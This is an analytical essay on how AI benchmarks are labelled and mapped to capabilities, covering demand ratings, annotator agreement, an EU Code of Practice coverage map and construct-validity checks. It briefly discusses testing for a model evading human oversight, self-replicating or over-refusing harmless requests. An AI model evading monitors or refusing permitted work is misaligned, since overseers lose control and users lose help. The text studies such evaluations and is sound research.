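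The *Nature* supplement applies the rubrics to more benchmarks that people cite as evidence about reasoning. GSM8K's items are at the low end of the reasoning scales, so a nearly perfect score shows little more than that a system can turn a short word problem into a few steps of arithmetic. Most GPQA items need moderate reasoning, around level 3, and much more knowledge. The ratings suggest that GPQA's harder subset, Diamond, is harder because it requires more knowledge and more awareness of what one doesn't know. It requires slightly less reasoning than the full set. These ratings are fairly good evidence against listing GPQA scores under "graduate-level reasoning", as one developer did.

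A similar comparison helps with RIMO, a benchmark of olympiad problems. One part requires a number and the other a proof, and models do much worse on the proofs. RIMO's designers attributed the drop to weak mathematical reasoning. According to the ratings, however, the proofs also demand considerably more skill in understanding and expressing ideas. They are also graded differently.

Neither test of a label is decisive by itself. An extra demand matters only when some of the systems being compared struggle to meet it. Every GSM8K problem requires some ability to read English, but that can't explain differences in score between models that all read well enough. A narrow range of difficulty can also be appropriate. An exam for junior accountants needs items around the level where a candidate becomes fit for the job, not much harder ones. A narrow range is a problem when someone uses the score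 to claim that a system is good at reasoning in general, or to track progress after most systems have passed that range.

### Reading an ability from the results

Once items have demand levels, researchers can plot how often a system succeeds at each level and fit a curve that falls as demand rises. Zhou and colleagues define the system's ability as the level at which it succeeds half the time. Llama-3.1-405B, a large model from Meta, has an ability of 4.3 for knowledge of the natural sciences. It answers more than half of the questions correctly at level 4 and fewer than half at level 5, so it can still miss questions below 4.3.

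An ability measured this way depends less on the mix of items than an average score does. Llama got 62% of the items used to plot that curve right. Adding 500 copies of every level 5 item would lower that average to below 40%, but the success rate at each level, and therefore the ability, would stay the same. The method also needs results from only one system, whereas factor analysis infers abilities from how the scores of many systems vary together.

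In practice, they calculate the ability as the area under the curve, which is nearly the same number if the system starts close to 100% at level 0. They also assume that every system fails at an imaginary level 20, which helps fix the shape of the curve. An ability above 5 is therefore an extrapolation beyond the levels in the rubrics.

Ideally, each of these curves would use items that demand only one capability, but such items hardly exist. Zhou and colleagues instead use what they call a dominant slice. For a given scale and level, they keep an item at that level only if none of its other demands is higher. At level 2 of "identifying relevant information", for example, they would keep a question about a city's population that has a 2 on that scale and nothing above 2 on the others, but discard a medical calculation that also has a 5 for applied science. For Llama's natural science curve,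 3,785 of the 16,108 items passed this filter.

However, the filter allows ties, so an item with a 4 for both natural science and quantitative reasoning counts toward both curves. A system that knows the science but can't do the calculation will fail the item, which will lower its estimated ability on both scales. According to the supplement, the results depend on how demands occur together in this collection, and the estimates may be worse when items are less pure.

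Comparing a system's abilities with an item's demands gives a prediction of whether the system will succeed on the item. The preprint's example is a system with abilities (1, 2, 4, 2) facing an item with demands (0, 4, 1, 0). The system exceeds the item's demands on every ability except the second, where it has 2 and the item requires 4. Zhou and colleagues therefore predict failure and attribute it to the second ability. They can also ask what would change the outcome, such as lowering the item's demand for the second ability to 1.

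To get a probability, we need a rule for combining the four comparisons. In the supplement, the researchers convert each difference between ability *a* and demand *d* into a chance of success with the formula 1/(1 + *e*<sup>−(*a* − *d*)</sup>).

| | Ability | Demand | Difference | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 0 | +1 | 73% |
| Second | 2 | 4 | −2 | 12% |
| Third | 4 | 1 | +3 | 95% |
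| Fourth | 2 | 0 | +2 | 88% |

If the system has to meet every demand, its overall chance can't exceed 12%, so failure is a good prediction. But the rules they tested are all averages. One of them, the geometric mean (the fourth root of the product of the four numbers), gives 52% here, ignoring lucky guesses, because strengths elsewhere partly make up for the weakness. The prediction of failure assumes that no other ability can substitute for the second. That is reasonable for many items, such as a chemistry question that requires knowing the chemistry, but you can't tell from the ratings which items those are.

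Profiles like these can still explain some puzzling results. OlymMATH, another set of olympiad problems, has an easy and a hard half. A mid-sized model that DeepSeek released scored 61.8% on the easy half and 13.3% on the hard one. The reasoning demands are mostly around level 3 in the easy half and level 4 in the hard half. This model's ability lies between those levels, where its success rate falls fastest as demands rise. A much stronger or weaker model would show a smaller drop. So a large gap between the halves means that the hard half is above the model's level, not that it can't reason.

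### Searching for items by capability

ADeLe limits users to 18 scales, which may not cover the capability they're interested in. *BenchBrowser* (Diddee, Yauney and colleagues, 2026) instead introduces a search tool. A user describes a capability in ordinary words, such as "organic chemistry" or "creative writing", and gets a list of relevant items from more than 20 collections of benchmarks.

The tool has a language model write three sample test questions for the capability the user describes. It then searches a database of about 70,000 existing items for ones with similar meanings, and a language model removes the results that are obviously unrelated. Searching for the user's exact words works poorly, because a question that tests creative writing rarely contains the phrase "creative writing".

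Diddee and colleagues used it to look for gaps in coverage. They searched for six variants of each of 20 broad skills, changing one detail at a time. For "write a function in Python", a language model judged 87% of the retrieved items relevant. The figure was 74% for C++, 48% for Rust, 35% for JavaScript, 29% for Java and 10% for Go. Differences between kinds of story were smaller, from 76% for fantasy to 52% for historical fiction. A plain keyword search showed similar patterns, so the gaps probably come from the benchmarks rather than the search method. A company that writes software in Go would therefore learn little from most "coding" scores.

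A second audit covered capabilities that already have a dedicated benchmark, and compared how eight models ranked on that benchmark and on the retrieved items. Sometimes the rankings roughly agreed and sometimes they reversed. Models that ranked near the top on BIG-bench's multiple-choice questions about Hinduism could rank near the bottom on retrieved items from HellaSwag, a test in which a model picks the best continuation of a passage.

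This does not show that two tests of knowledge about Hinduism disagree. One of the HellaSwag passages, the start of a guide to learning about ancient Hinduism, is related only by topic, since a model could choose a sensible continuation without knowing anything about the religion's gods. Diddee and colleagues recognise that topical relevance may not be enough. The tool is good at finding candidates, but someone still has to read each item and work out what a correct answer requires.

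### Annotators who agree and are wrong

Deciding whether an item is relevant is difficult even for people who work in the field. Diddee and colleagues had ten of them check the results of 71 searches. Three people judged each item, making 4,260 judgments in total. Their agreement was low, with a Fleiss's kappa between 0.10 and 0.29, depending on the type of search.

Like the agreement scores in Bean and colleagues' review, kappa corrects for chance. Fleiss's version handles three or more annotators. Cohen's version, for two, is

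$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

where *P<sub>o</sub>* is the share of items on which they agree and *P<sub>e</sub>* is the share on which they would agree if each kept the same proportion of yeses but assigned them at random. A low kappa doesn't always mean that people disagree often. It was lowest for searches by topic, where people's average relevance score was 0.96 out of 1. When nearly everything is relevant, chance agreement is already high, and a few differences are enough to bring kappa down. Most of the disagreements were also between "relevant" and "partially relevant".

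A more serious problem is that kappa can be high even when the labels are wrong, because it measures only agreement between annotators. Suppose two annotators label 100 items according to whether each requires finding security flaws in software, and both count any item that involves code or mentions security. They may agree on nearly every item while counting many that don't require finding a flaw.

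| | Second annotator: yes | Second annotator: no |
|---|---|---|
| **First annotator: yes** | 49 | 1 |
| **First annotator: no** | 1 | 49 |

Two raters agree on 98 of the 100 items. Each says yes half the time, so they would agree on 50 by chance. Kappa is therefore (0.98 − 0.50)/(1 − 0.50) = 0.96, which is almost perfect agreement.

Now suppose security experts review every item and find that only ten require finding a flaw, all of them among the 49 that both annotators accepted. The other items the annotators accepted were ordinary programming tasks and questions about the history of computer worms. Each annotator agrees with the experts on 60 items, the ten real cases and the 50 that the annotator rejected. Chance agreement is again 50%, so kappa is only (0.60 − 0.50)/(1 − 0.50) = 0.20. A report based on these labels would state that 50 items cover the skill when only ten do, and the agreement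 between the two annotators would make the labels look reliable.

This could easily happen with ADeLe, because its annotators weren't independent in the relevant sense. The people who rated the items co-wrote the paper and discussed their larger disagreements until they reached a consensus, and GPT-4o used the same rubrics and examples. Zhou and colleagues say that the levels have no ground truth and that human ratings aren't a gold standard. High agreement shows that the rubrics are clear enough for others to apply, but not that they describe the right thing. The same caution applies to other studies that count labelled questions, such as Bench-2-CoP.

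In one of the supplement's examples, the human annotators and GPT-4o seem to have made the same error. A celebrity is the subject of rumours that the public will believe if she stays silent and that will spread further if she denies them. The question is which of four statements must be true, and the best answer is that she can't stop the rumours from harming her reputation. Both the humans and GPT-4o rated the question 5 for modelling other minds, which by the definition of the levels means that at most about 3 people in 10,000 could answer it. GPT-4o answered it correctly, and the answer follows from an ordinary step of logic, noticing that both options end badly. Zhou and colleagues accept that both annotators may be wrong in cases like this.

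Automatic judges can also rate items as more relevant than people do. For capabilities with a dedicated benchmark, BenchBrowser's judge rated the retrieved items 0.88 for relevance on average, while people rated them 0.58. The ratings were much closer for other types of search, so a judge that agrees with people on one set of items may not agree with them on another.

### Does the rated demand match what a model does?

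Even a correct rating describes only what an item seems to demand, usually of a person, and a model may get the answer in another way. It may have seen the question before, which is why ADeLe includes a scale for atypicality. It may also use a method the annotators didn't think of, such as replacing a faulty login page with a standard one without looking for the flaw.

The best evidence for ADeLe's ratings is that they predict which items a language model will get right. Zhou and colleagues trained a simple statistical model on the 18 demand levels and the guessing score. Given one item that a language model solved and one that it failed, the statistical model picked out the solved one about 84% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. When they instead asked GPT-4o for a single rating of each item's difficulty, the figure was about 73%. On benchmarks that the statistical model hadn't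 seen, the two figures were about 75% and 70%. The scales therefore contain information beyond general difficulty, though their advantage is smaller on unfamiliar benchmarks.

Good predictions don't prove that each scale measures the ability it is named after. A predictor that used only atypicality, volume and the guessing score, none of which is a cognitive ability, also did fairly well. For a few scales, including modelling other minds, success was only weakly related to the rated demand, even among items where that demand was dominant. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to how few items test those abilities, which is plausible but doesn't rule out bad labels.

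The label affects how we interpret one of their more surprising findings. Models trained to reason at length before answering did clearly better on the items for modelling other minds, and the researchers suggest that such reasoning may help with social understanding. But they point out that there were only about 300 of these items. If many of them resemble the celebrity question, these models may simply be better at logic.

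Models can also fail for reasons that none of the 18 scales covers. Li, Yuan and Xu (2026) describe a case from Baidu in *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement*. They label items by the information supplied, the type of task, the operations needed to solve it and the form the answer must take. After further training, one model's score on BIG-bench Hard, a set of difficult BIG-bench tasks, fell by 47%, which looked like a loss of reasoning ability. Sorting the failures by the required form of the answer showed that the model often gave the right answer and then kept writing. The training had accidentally stopped teaching it when to end a text. After they corrected this, without changing the training data, the score rose from 25 to 66, higher than before the drop.

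Li and colleagues found the cause by changing one thing and retesting the model, and researchers could check demand ratings the same way. They could rewrite the celebrity question to be about a valve that leaks whether it is open or shut, with the same logic but no people. If models do equally well on both versions, the original wasn't testing their understanding of other minds, regardless of the rating the annotators agreed on.

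## What do coverage maps show, and what do they miss?

A coverage map is a table that shows how many benchmarks or items people have labelled with each capability. Hudson's table of banking benchmarks and work activities is one example. These maps appeal to regulators and funders because an empty row suggests a test that somebody should build. But the number in a row depends on which benchmarks the mapmakers included and what they accepted as a match, so it can be high or low for reasons that have little to do with how well anyone tests the capability.

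In 2025, a team of researchers in AI safety, ethics and regulation made a coverage map for the European Code of Practice by sorting 194,955 benchmark questions under the 13 capabilities and 9 propensities in a draft of the Code. They published the counts for each benchmark and their labelling instructions, so readers can work out where the numbers come from.

### From six benchmarks to a map

The researchers chose six benchmarks that, in their view, AI companies most often report when they release a model.

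| Benchmark | Subject | Questions | In the expert sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Exams in 57 academic and professional subjects | 115,700 | 317 |
| BBQ | Social stereotypes | 58,492 | 160 |
| CommonsenseQA | Everyday knowledge | 10,962 | 30 |
| BIG-bench Hard | Tasks that earlier models found difficult | 6,511 | 30 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Very hard questions by subject experts | 2,500 | 30 |
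| TruthfulQA | Common misconceptions | 790 | 30 |

Five experts labelled a sample of 597 questions, after practising together on 20. Most questions had only one annotator, but at least two experts independently labelled about 120 questions, and the team settled disagreements by discussion. A question could have several labels or none.

Three language models then labelled the same sample. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash agreed most closely with the experts, with a kappa of 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for propensities, so the researchers had it label all 194,955 questions. They told it to apply a label if the question tests the attribute directly, if a correct answer necessarily demonstrates it, or if the question's main concern relates to it. They also told it to ignore tangential connections and general prerequisites such as understanding language.

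Like any kappa, these figures measure only agreement, and they provide almost no information about rare labels. Gemini found 17 questions in the whole collection about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The sample contains about one in 327 questions, so it probably included none of the 17, in which case the experts could not check whether the model recognises such questions.

This table gives some of the results, using the counts for the separate benchmarks.

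| Heading | Questions | Largest contributor |
|---|---|---|
| Tendency to hallucinate (make things up) | 106,680 | MMLU, 88,648 |
| Discriminatory bias | 55,831 | BBQ, 54,202 |
| Unreliable performance | 36,058 | MMLU, 27,816 |
| Processing several kinds of input | 9,502 | MMLU, 6,649 |
| Long-term planning | 851 | BIG-bench Hard, 574 |
| Manipulating, persuading or deceiving | 642 | BIG-bench Hard, 300 |
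| Offensive hacking | 31 | MMLU, 29 |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | 17 | MMLU, 16 |
| Operating autonomously | 5 | MMLU, 4 |
| Evading human oversight | 0 | None |
| Replicating or improving itself | 0 | None |
| Automating AI research | 0 | None |

Elsewhere in the paper, the total for hallucination is 104,640 rather than 106,680, and a few other rows have smaller mismatches, but none of these differences changes the overall pattern.

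The headline percentages also differ between versions of the paper. The earlier abstract gives 53.7% for hallucination and 28.9% for discriminatory bias, which are shares of all 194,955 questions. The revised abstract gives 61.6% for hallucination and 31.2% for unreliable performance, each the average of that heading's shares of the six benchmarks. The hallucination shares are 77% of MMLU, 7% of BBQ, 83% of CommonsenseQA, 36% of BIG-bench Hard, 74% of Humanity's Last Exam and 93% of TruthfulQA.

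The average gives BBQ no more weight than TruthfulQA, though BBQ has 74 times as many questions, so bias drops from second place to third. The earlier figures better describe the collection as a whole, and the later ones a typical benchmark in it.

### What fills the full cells

Nearly all the hallucination questions are ordinary factual questions. The instructions to Gemini define hallucination as generating false information, and the experts had to identify every propensity a response could reveal. Almost any exam question therefore qualifies, because a wrong answer is a false statement.

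Suppose a model has to say which of four rivers flows through Budapest. It doesn't know, so it guesses, and it guesses wrong. This shows that it lacks a piece of knowledge, but not whether it would have invented an answer in a conversation, where it could have admitted that it wasn't sure. A designer could come closer to measuring this by adding "I don't know" as a fifth option and counting how often the model chooses it over a wrong answer.

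The researchers themselves say that MMLU tests hallucination only incidentally and doesn't separate it from a lack of knowledge. They contrast it with TruthfulQA, whose designers wrote questions to draw out falsehoods. TruthfulQA supplies 738 of the 106,680 questions, or 0.7%.

The count for processing several kinds of input has a similar problem. This label makes up 81% of all the capability labels, but most of the questions that received it contain no picture or sound. For example, a geometry question that describes a diagram in words gets the label. The researchers call the count highly misleading. Their instructions may have contributed to the problem by defining the capability as "Processing text, images, audio, video", since every question contains text.

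Counting individual questions is an odd way to assess coverage of unreliable performance. Reliability means consistent results, so measuring it takes repeated runs of the same question or several versions of it. The researchers found no benchmark in the collection that systematically checks whether a model gives the same answer the next day or copes with small changes in wording.

Other questions get a label because their topic is related to it. The map lists about 800 questions under misalignment with human intent, but most come from philosophy exams and test knowledge of ethical theories. An example in Gemini's instructions encourages this labelling by treating a question about the effects of racial bias in hiring as a test of discriminatory bias. A model could answer that question well and still discriminate when it sorts job applications.

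The strangest cell is the tendency to use capabilities harmfully. All 1,852 of its questions come from Humanity's Last Exam, and the researchers credit that benchmark's forward-looking design. But it's hard to see how expert-written exam questions could measure that tendency. The same benchmark has 1,852 questions under hallucination and 1,855 under unreliable performance, so Gemini probably gave the same questions all three labels. Somebody should read a sample of them before treating this cell as covered.

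In some full cells, the questions do test the capability they are counted under. BBQ, which supplies 97% of the bias questions, was built to detect stereotyping. The weakness is that the cell relies almost entirely on this one benchmark, which covers nine characteristics from a mainly Western point of view.

These errors get worse when the researchers combine headings into the Code's four main risks. They put harmful manipulation at 88.2% coverage by adding up the questions on hallucination, bias, manipulation, several kinds of input and misalignment. Only 642 of those questions, 0.3% of the collection, are labelled as being about manipulating, persuading or deceiving people. The researchers conclude that the industry is well equipped to measure risks from misinformation and stereotyping, which seems much too generous when most of the evidence is exam questions. They count 844 questions for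 loss of control, but 813 of these are the misalignment questions they also counted under harmful manipulation, leaving 31 others.

### Training questions in the count

MMLU usually has far fewer than 115,700 questions. The entry *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) dataset* in the catalogue of TIB, a German science library, gives its size as 15,908.

The rest is almost certainly training material. Designers often divide a dataset into parts called splits, some for training systems and others for testing them. For abstract algebra, TensorFlow's *hendrycks_test*, a page that describes MMLU for users of that machine-learning software, lists 100 test questions, 11 validation questions, 5 development questions and 99,842 in an auxiliary training split. Subtracting 99,842 from 115,700 leaves 15,858, which is 50 away from the library's figure.

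Training questions don't count toward a reported MMLU score. EvalScope, a program for running benchmarks, scores models on the test split and by default puts five worked examples from the development split in the prompt.

CommonsenseQA has the same problem. Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for "commonsense_qa"* lists 9,741 training questions, 1,221 validation questions and 1,140 test questions. The map's figure of 10,962 is the sum of the first two, so the map appears to include the training questions and leave out the test questions. Together, the two training splits account for 109,583 questions, or 56% of the collection.

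We can estimate how this affects the counts without knowing which questions received which labels. MMLU has only 15,858 questions outside its training split, so at least 72,790 of the 88,648 MMLU questions labelled as testing hallucination must be training questions. CommonsenseQA has only 1,221 questions outside its training split. Even if all the non-training questions in both benchmarks counted as tests of hallucination, the total for all six benchmarks would be 26,017 rather than 106,680.

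Without the two training splits, the collection would have 85,372 questions. BBQ's bias questions would make up at least 63% of them, and hallucination questions at most 31%. Bias, the second-largest heading in the earlier abstract, would therefore overtake hallucination, the largest. Removing the splits would affect the averages in the revised abstract less, because MMLU and CommonsenseQA each contribute only a sixth of the result. Those averages could still change if the training questions differ in kind from the others.

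The nearly empty cells don't depend on the training splits in the same way. Removing questions would leave the zeros unchanged and could only lower the counts of 17 for weapons and 31 for hacking.

### What an empty cell means

A zero for self-replication means that Gemini found no question about it in these six benchmarks. The researchers argue that the zeros would hold even with a significant rate of labelling errors. The expert sample can't establish that, for the reason given above, but it's probably true, since a set of questions about everyday knowledge is unlikely to include a test of self-replication.

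The researchers go further, though, and write that the field is building more powerful models without testing for the capabilities that most worry safety researchers. The map isn't evidence for this, because the collection leaves out the kinds of benchmark that would include such tests. It has no benchmark in which a model works on a software project or operates a computer, and no specialised test of dangerous capabilities. A test of whether a model evades oversight, for instance, would normally need a monitor and a reason for the model to get past it, which a multiple-choice exam doesn't provide.

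Such tests existed when the researchers made the map. Vanschoren (2025), in *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks*, surveyed them for the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, and cites another survey that lists 144 safety evaluations. Tests for hacking include Meta's CyberSecEval. For loss of control, Vanschoren mentions the time-horizon metric from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. The metric estimates the length of task, measured by the time a skilled human would need, at which a model succeeds 50% of the time. MLE-bench, which tests models on machine-learning engineering, would be an obvious candidate for the row on automating AI research.

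The map and Vanschoren rank the risks in nearly opposite orders. On the map, harmful manipulation has 88.2% coverage and hacking has 0.8%. Vanschoren describes hacking as "a quite mature field" for benchmarks and manipulation as one in its early stages. *CyScenarioBench*, from Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, reports that existing hacking benchmarks are gradually becoming saturated, meaning that the leading models score so close to the maximum that their results are not very informative. The problem it describes is that the tests set isolated tasks rather than whole attacks, not that there are hardly any tests.

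The researchers have a reasonable defence of their choice. They wanted to compare the Code with the evidence that companies publicly and routinely offer. They knew that companies also commission confidential tests from outside organisations, but a regulator can't rely on results that nobody outside the company has seen. This defence supports a narrower claim, that six popular question sets don't cover the Code's more alarming capabilities. It also depends on those six being a fair selection of what companies report. They certainly wouldn't be today, since Berndt and colleagues found nine coding benchmarks in the reports for just three models released in 2026.

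The narrower claim is still useful, because a company that reported only these six scores would give a regulator no direct evidence about self-replication or evading oversight. Correcting the counts strengthens that conclusion, since it lowers the counts in the filled cells without filling any empty ones. Adding a coding benchmark might still leave those cells empty, unless the mapmaker accepts incidental links.

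### Looking for gaps inside a model

A map with fixed headings can't show a gap in something nobody thought to list. In December 2025, another research group published a method that takes its headings from inside a language model instead.

A model processes text as long lists of numbers. Researchers can train a separate network, called a sparse autoencoder, to break these numbers down into tens of thousands of features, of which only a few are active at any time. Each feature has a short, automatically generated description, such as "Cooking time durations in recipe instructions". The group ran benchmark items through a model and recorded which features became active. If a feature is rarely active on a benchmark's items, the benchmark may be missing that concept. They could also look for concepts that the model handles badly by comparing scores on the items where each feature was active.

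They applied this to five models and more than a dozen benchmarks. In the main analysis, which used the small model Llama 3.1 8B, all but one benchmark missed at least 30% of the features. Some of these gaps are to be expected, since the features include recipes and photo editing, which a logic test has no reason to cover. The group therefore used Gemini 2.5 Flash to pick out missing features that seemed to fall within each benchmark's purpose.

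Some results are easy to check against other facts. In SWE-bench, which consists of repairs to Python software, compilation and computer security were among the most underrepresented concepts, which is consistent with the fact that none of the benchmark's 12 software projects is a compiler or a security tool. The group also found that MMLU lacked coverage of the Arab Spring and the Cuban Missile Crisis. Across all the benchmarks, it found many items connected with authority and following instructions, but few connected with politely refusing a request.

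The coverage scores were fairly stable, with a standard deviation of 0.025 when the researchers repeated the analysis 100 times, leaving out a random 20% of the items each time. An autoencoder trained on a different model, Google's Gemma 2 2B, found similar themes, though the individual features didn't match one to one. A group of related features is therefore better evidence of a gap than a single feature.

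The main difficulty is that a feature often tracks what a text is about rather than what someone needs to answer it. Llama 3.1 8B can't process images, but the group found that one of its features, labelled as concerning image contrast, responded to text about photo editing. Treating that feature as evidence of vision would be the same mistake as counting a written description of a diagram as a test of vision.

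It also affects the missing concepts. According to the analysis, AGIEval, a benchmark of exam questions, lacks "The need for thorough and objective assessment of evidence". That could mean its questions rarely mention assessing evidence, even if many of them require it. The researchers warn that an active feature doesn't imply competence. It seems just as important that an inactive feature doesn't show that the items leave the skill out. The researchers also point out that the method can't find a concept the model doesn't represent, and that a low score on a concept may only mean that it appears in the hardest items.

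This method is good at finding missing topics, which is roughly what someone revising MMLU's history questions would want. It is less useful for the Code of Practice, where the important gaps are in what a model can do or tends to do.

### How regulators use claims about coverage

Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model that has "high-impact capabilities" counts as posing systemic risk, and its developer must meet stricter requirements. The Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. Somebody therefore has to choose benchmarks that represent capability in general.

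*A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models* (Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren, 2025) suggests a method for doing this. It is another study for the Joint Research Centre by outside experts, whose views aren't the Commission's. Its possible benchmark set consists of MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU), the Diamond subset of GPQA, the hardest level of MATH, the programming test HumanEval, and parts of SWE-bench Verified and MLE-bench. One criterion for including a benchmark is whether it measures general capabilities or adds skills that the others don't test, so the proposal makes a coverage claim about the set as a whole.

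They then combine the scores into one number. A statistical technique called principal component analysis finds the weighted combination of scores that best captures the differences between models. With the first four benchmarks and more than 30 models, they got

$$\text{score} = 2.60\,M + 3.27\,G + 2.30\,H + 1.98\,P - 5.25$$

where *M*, *G*, *H* and *P* are the shares of correct answers on MMLU-Pro, GPQA Diamond, MATH and HumanEval. If the regulator used OpenAI's GPT-4o as the reference model, the threshold would be 0.99. A model that got about 61.5% on all four tests would just reach it.

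A total like this loses much of the benefit of selecting varied benchmarks. A model with 80% on MMLU-Pro, 71% on GPQA Diamond and 80% on MATH would pass the threshold even if it failed every programming problem in HumanEval. This doesn't matter much if the aim is only to identify the most advanced models, which is how the Act defines the category, and real models are rarely so lopsided. But passing the threshold doesn't show that a model is highly capable in everything the set covers. Hobbhahn and colleagues make a related point about the selection, that coding benchmarks would be no use for assessing biological capabilities.

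Vanschoren separately proposes classifying models by safety benchmarks as well, because a model with unremarkable general scores could still help someone carry out a cyberattack. All models would take relatively cheap capability tests, along with quick checks for manipulation and loss of control. Those above a threshold, or intended for sensitive uses such as medical diagnosis, would go on to more expensive tests of specific risks.

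Vanschoren describes the safety benchmarks as a filter for harmful propensities, but several of the examples measure capabilities. CyberSecEval includes tests of whether a model can carry out attacks. METR's metric measures how long a task a model can complete, which is only indirectly connected with loss of control. TruthfulQA appears under harmful manipulation, much as hallucination does on the Code of Practice map. A regulator adopting this scheme would need to decide whether each test measures a capability or a propensity.

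The Code of Practice applies after a model has been classified. Vanschoren worked from its third draft, which requires developers to always assess four risks: hacking, weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control. The draft calls for a variety of methods, including question sets, longer tasks, simulations, red-teaming (where people try to make a model misbehave) and human uplift studies, which measure how much a model helps people do something dangerous. It also requires evaluations to be accurate in the test setting, generalise to real-world contexts and give consistent results when repeated.

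A coverage map is of limited use for checking compliance with this. It can show that a developer has no test for one of the four risks. But a thousand questions under "offensive hacking" wouldn't show that the results carry over to real attacks, and a few realistic simulations might be much better evidence. The European Commission has publicised a Joint Research Centre review that gives nine reasons for caution about benchmarks, including that many don't measure what they claim to. A map based on the labels of such benchmarks will repeat the error.

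Maps are probably more useful for deciding which tests to build. The researchers who made the Code of Practice map suggest that the EU's AI Office could use the gaps to commission new evaluations, and Vanschoren also wants public incentives for benchmarks of the four risks. Using a map this way only works if the gaps are real. An official who relied on the map alone might pay for yet more tests of basic hacking and assume that manipulation needed no attention.

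### What a map needs to report

Mapmakers could easily avoid most of these mistakes by publishing a little more information with each count. They should list the benchmarks they included and explain what they left out, so that readers can tell whether a zero applies to six question sets or a whole field of research. They should also name the version and splits of each benchmark. A map meant to describe the evidence behind published scores should count only the questions used to compute those scores.

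The counting rule matters just as much, so readers need the exact instructions and some examples of labelled items, including borderline ones. The map would be better still if it had separate columns for items that target the capability and for incidental, indirect and topical links. On the Code of Practice map, this would separate TruthfulQA's questions from the tens of thousands of exam questions in the same row. If the mapmakers also check their labels against experts' judgements, they should check each heading separately and deliberately look for rare cases, since a random sample will contain hardly any.

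Finally, a count needs some indication of depth. The researchers illustrate their method with a question from Humanity's Last Exam in which the model has to push a boulder to a target on an eight-by-eight grid. The shortest solution takes 16 moves, and Gemini labelled it as long-horizon planning, forecasting or strategising. The question does require planning, but much less than running a project for several months, and both would add one to the same cell. Demand levels like those of Zhou and colleagues could show the difference, as could a note of how long the tasks take, how many distinct kinds there are and how many benchmarks they come from.

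A reader could then see that a row consists of 800 short puzzles from two sources, and decide whether that is enough for their purpose. If the mapmakers also release every question's label, anyone who prefers a stricter rule can apply it and recount.

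## Do model scores bear out the labels?

People or language models assign the labels on a coverage map by reading the questions, and researchers can also check those labels against model scores. If two benchmarks both measure reasoning, models that do well on one should usually do well on the other. Psychologists call this agreement convergent evidence. It is weak without discriminant evidence, which is that scores on the two benchmarks are more closely related to each other than to scores on a test of something else. Ryan Kearns's master's thesis, *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, gives the example of two mathematics benchmarks, MATH and FrontierMath. If scores on one are no more closely related to scores on the other than to scores on a history quiz, they are not evidence of a specifically mathematical ability.

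### Separating the concept from the format

Two tests can also agree because they share a format. Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, proposed a table that shows all three effects at once. To fill it in, a researcher measures several traits, each by several methods, and correlates every measurement with every other. According to Trochim's *The Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, Campbell and Fiske partly wanted to give researchers a practical method, which the network account of validity lacked.

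Suppose researchers give 50 language models four tests. Two are about arithmetic and two about history, and each subject has one multiple-choice test and one with written answers. These correlations are invented:

| | Arithmetic, multiple choice | Arithmetic, written | History, multiple choice | History, written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Arithmetic, multiple choice** | (0.92) | | | |
| **Arithmetic, written** | 0.70 | (0.90) | | |
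| **History, multiple choice** | 0.45 | 0.25 | (0.93) | |
| **History, written** | 0.22 | 0.40 | 0.68 | (0.89) |

The numbers in brackets show how consistent each test's scores are, for example when researchers split its items in half and compare the scores on the two halves. Lancaster University's glossary entry *Multitrait-multimethod matrix* calls these numbers the reliability diagonal. They should be the highest in the table, because a test whose own scores are barely consistent can't correlate strongly with any other measure.

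The two arithmetic tests correlate at 0.70 and the two history tests at 0.68, despite their different formats, which is convergent evidence for both labels. Tests that differ in both subject and format correlate at only 0.25 and 0.22, which is discriminant evidence. Tests of different subjects in the same format correlate at 0.45 and 0.40, about 0.2 higher because of the shared format.

The scores support the labels here because sharing a subject matters more than sharing a format. If the 0.70 and 0.68 were swapped with the 0.45 and 0.40, "good at multiple choice" would describe the scores better than "good at arithmetic".

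### Fifty-six benchmarks and 53 models

Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, applied this logic to 56 benchmarks and 53 language models from 31 model families. Nobody has tested every concept in every format, so existing benchmarks leave gaps in such a table. There is also no established test of reasoning to compare a new one with. The researchers therefore compared groups of benchmarks.

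They grouped the benchmarks by the concept named in the paper that introduced each one, or by HELM's category where there was one. Seventeen benchmarks went under four capability concepts: reasoning, knowledge, comprehension and summarisation. The other 39 went under seven safety concepts: refusal, over-refusal, safety detection, ethics, privacy, unsafe behaviour and bias. (Refusal tests reward a model for turning down harmful requests, and over-refusal tests penalise it for turning down harmless ones.)

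They then dropped eight benchmarks whose rankings weren't informative. On four, the best model beat the median model by less than 5% of the possible range. On the other four, three models ranked in a different order than in HELM's published results, which suggested that the scores depended on the format of the answers. In bAbI, one of these four, the prompt tells the model to reply with a single word, but 52 of the 1,000 questions ask for a two-step route, such as "west north". Forty-seven of the 53 models got all 52 wrong. Three models are too few for a precise check, but the bAbI example suggests that the check caught a real problem.

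For each pair of the remaining 48 benchmarks, Desai and colleagues calculated the Spearman correlation between their rankings of the models. The rankings were mostly similar when two benchmarks had the same capability label, but often weren't when they had the same safety label. For refusal, safety detection and bias, many of the correlations were near or below zero. On average, correlations were 0.29 higher within capability concepts than within safety concepts.

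Some disagreement about bias is to be expected, because the benchmarks define it in incompatible ways. DecodingTrust-Fair has a model predict people's incomes and penalises differences between its predictions for different groups. Another of the benchmarks rewards a model for treating groups differently when the context calls for it. A model that always ignores race and sex could do well on the first and badly on the second. For the second test, the researchers also told models to answer as though they didn't know any protected characteristics, according to the prompts listed in the paper's appendix. That instruction would push models towards failing the test, so it may account for part of the disagreement.

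### Knowledge and reasoning

The capability benchmarks have the opposite problem, because their scores correlate whether or not they share a label. Leaving out summarisation, which does stand apart, the average correlation between benchmarks with the same capability label was the same, to two decimal places, as between benchmarks with different labels.

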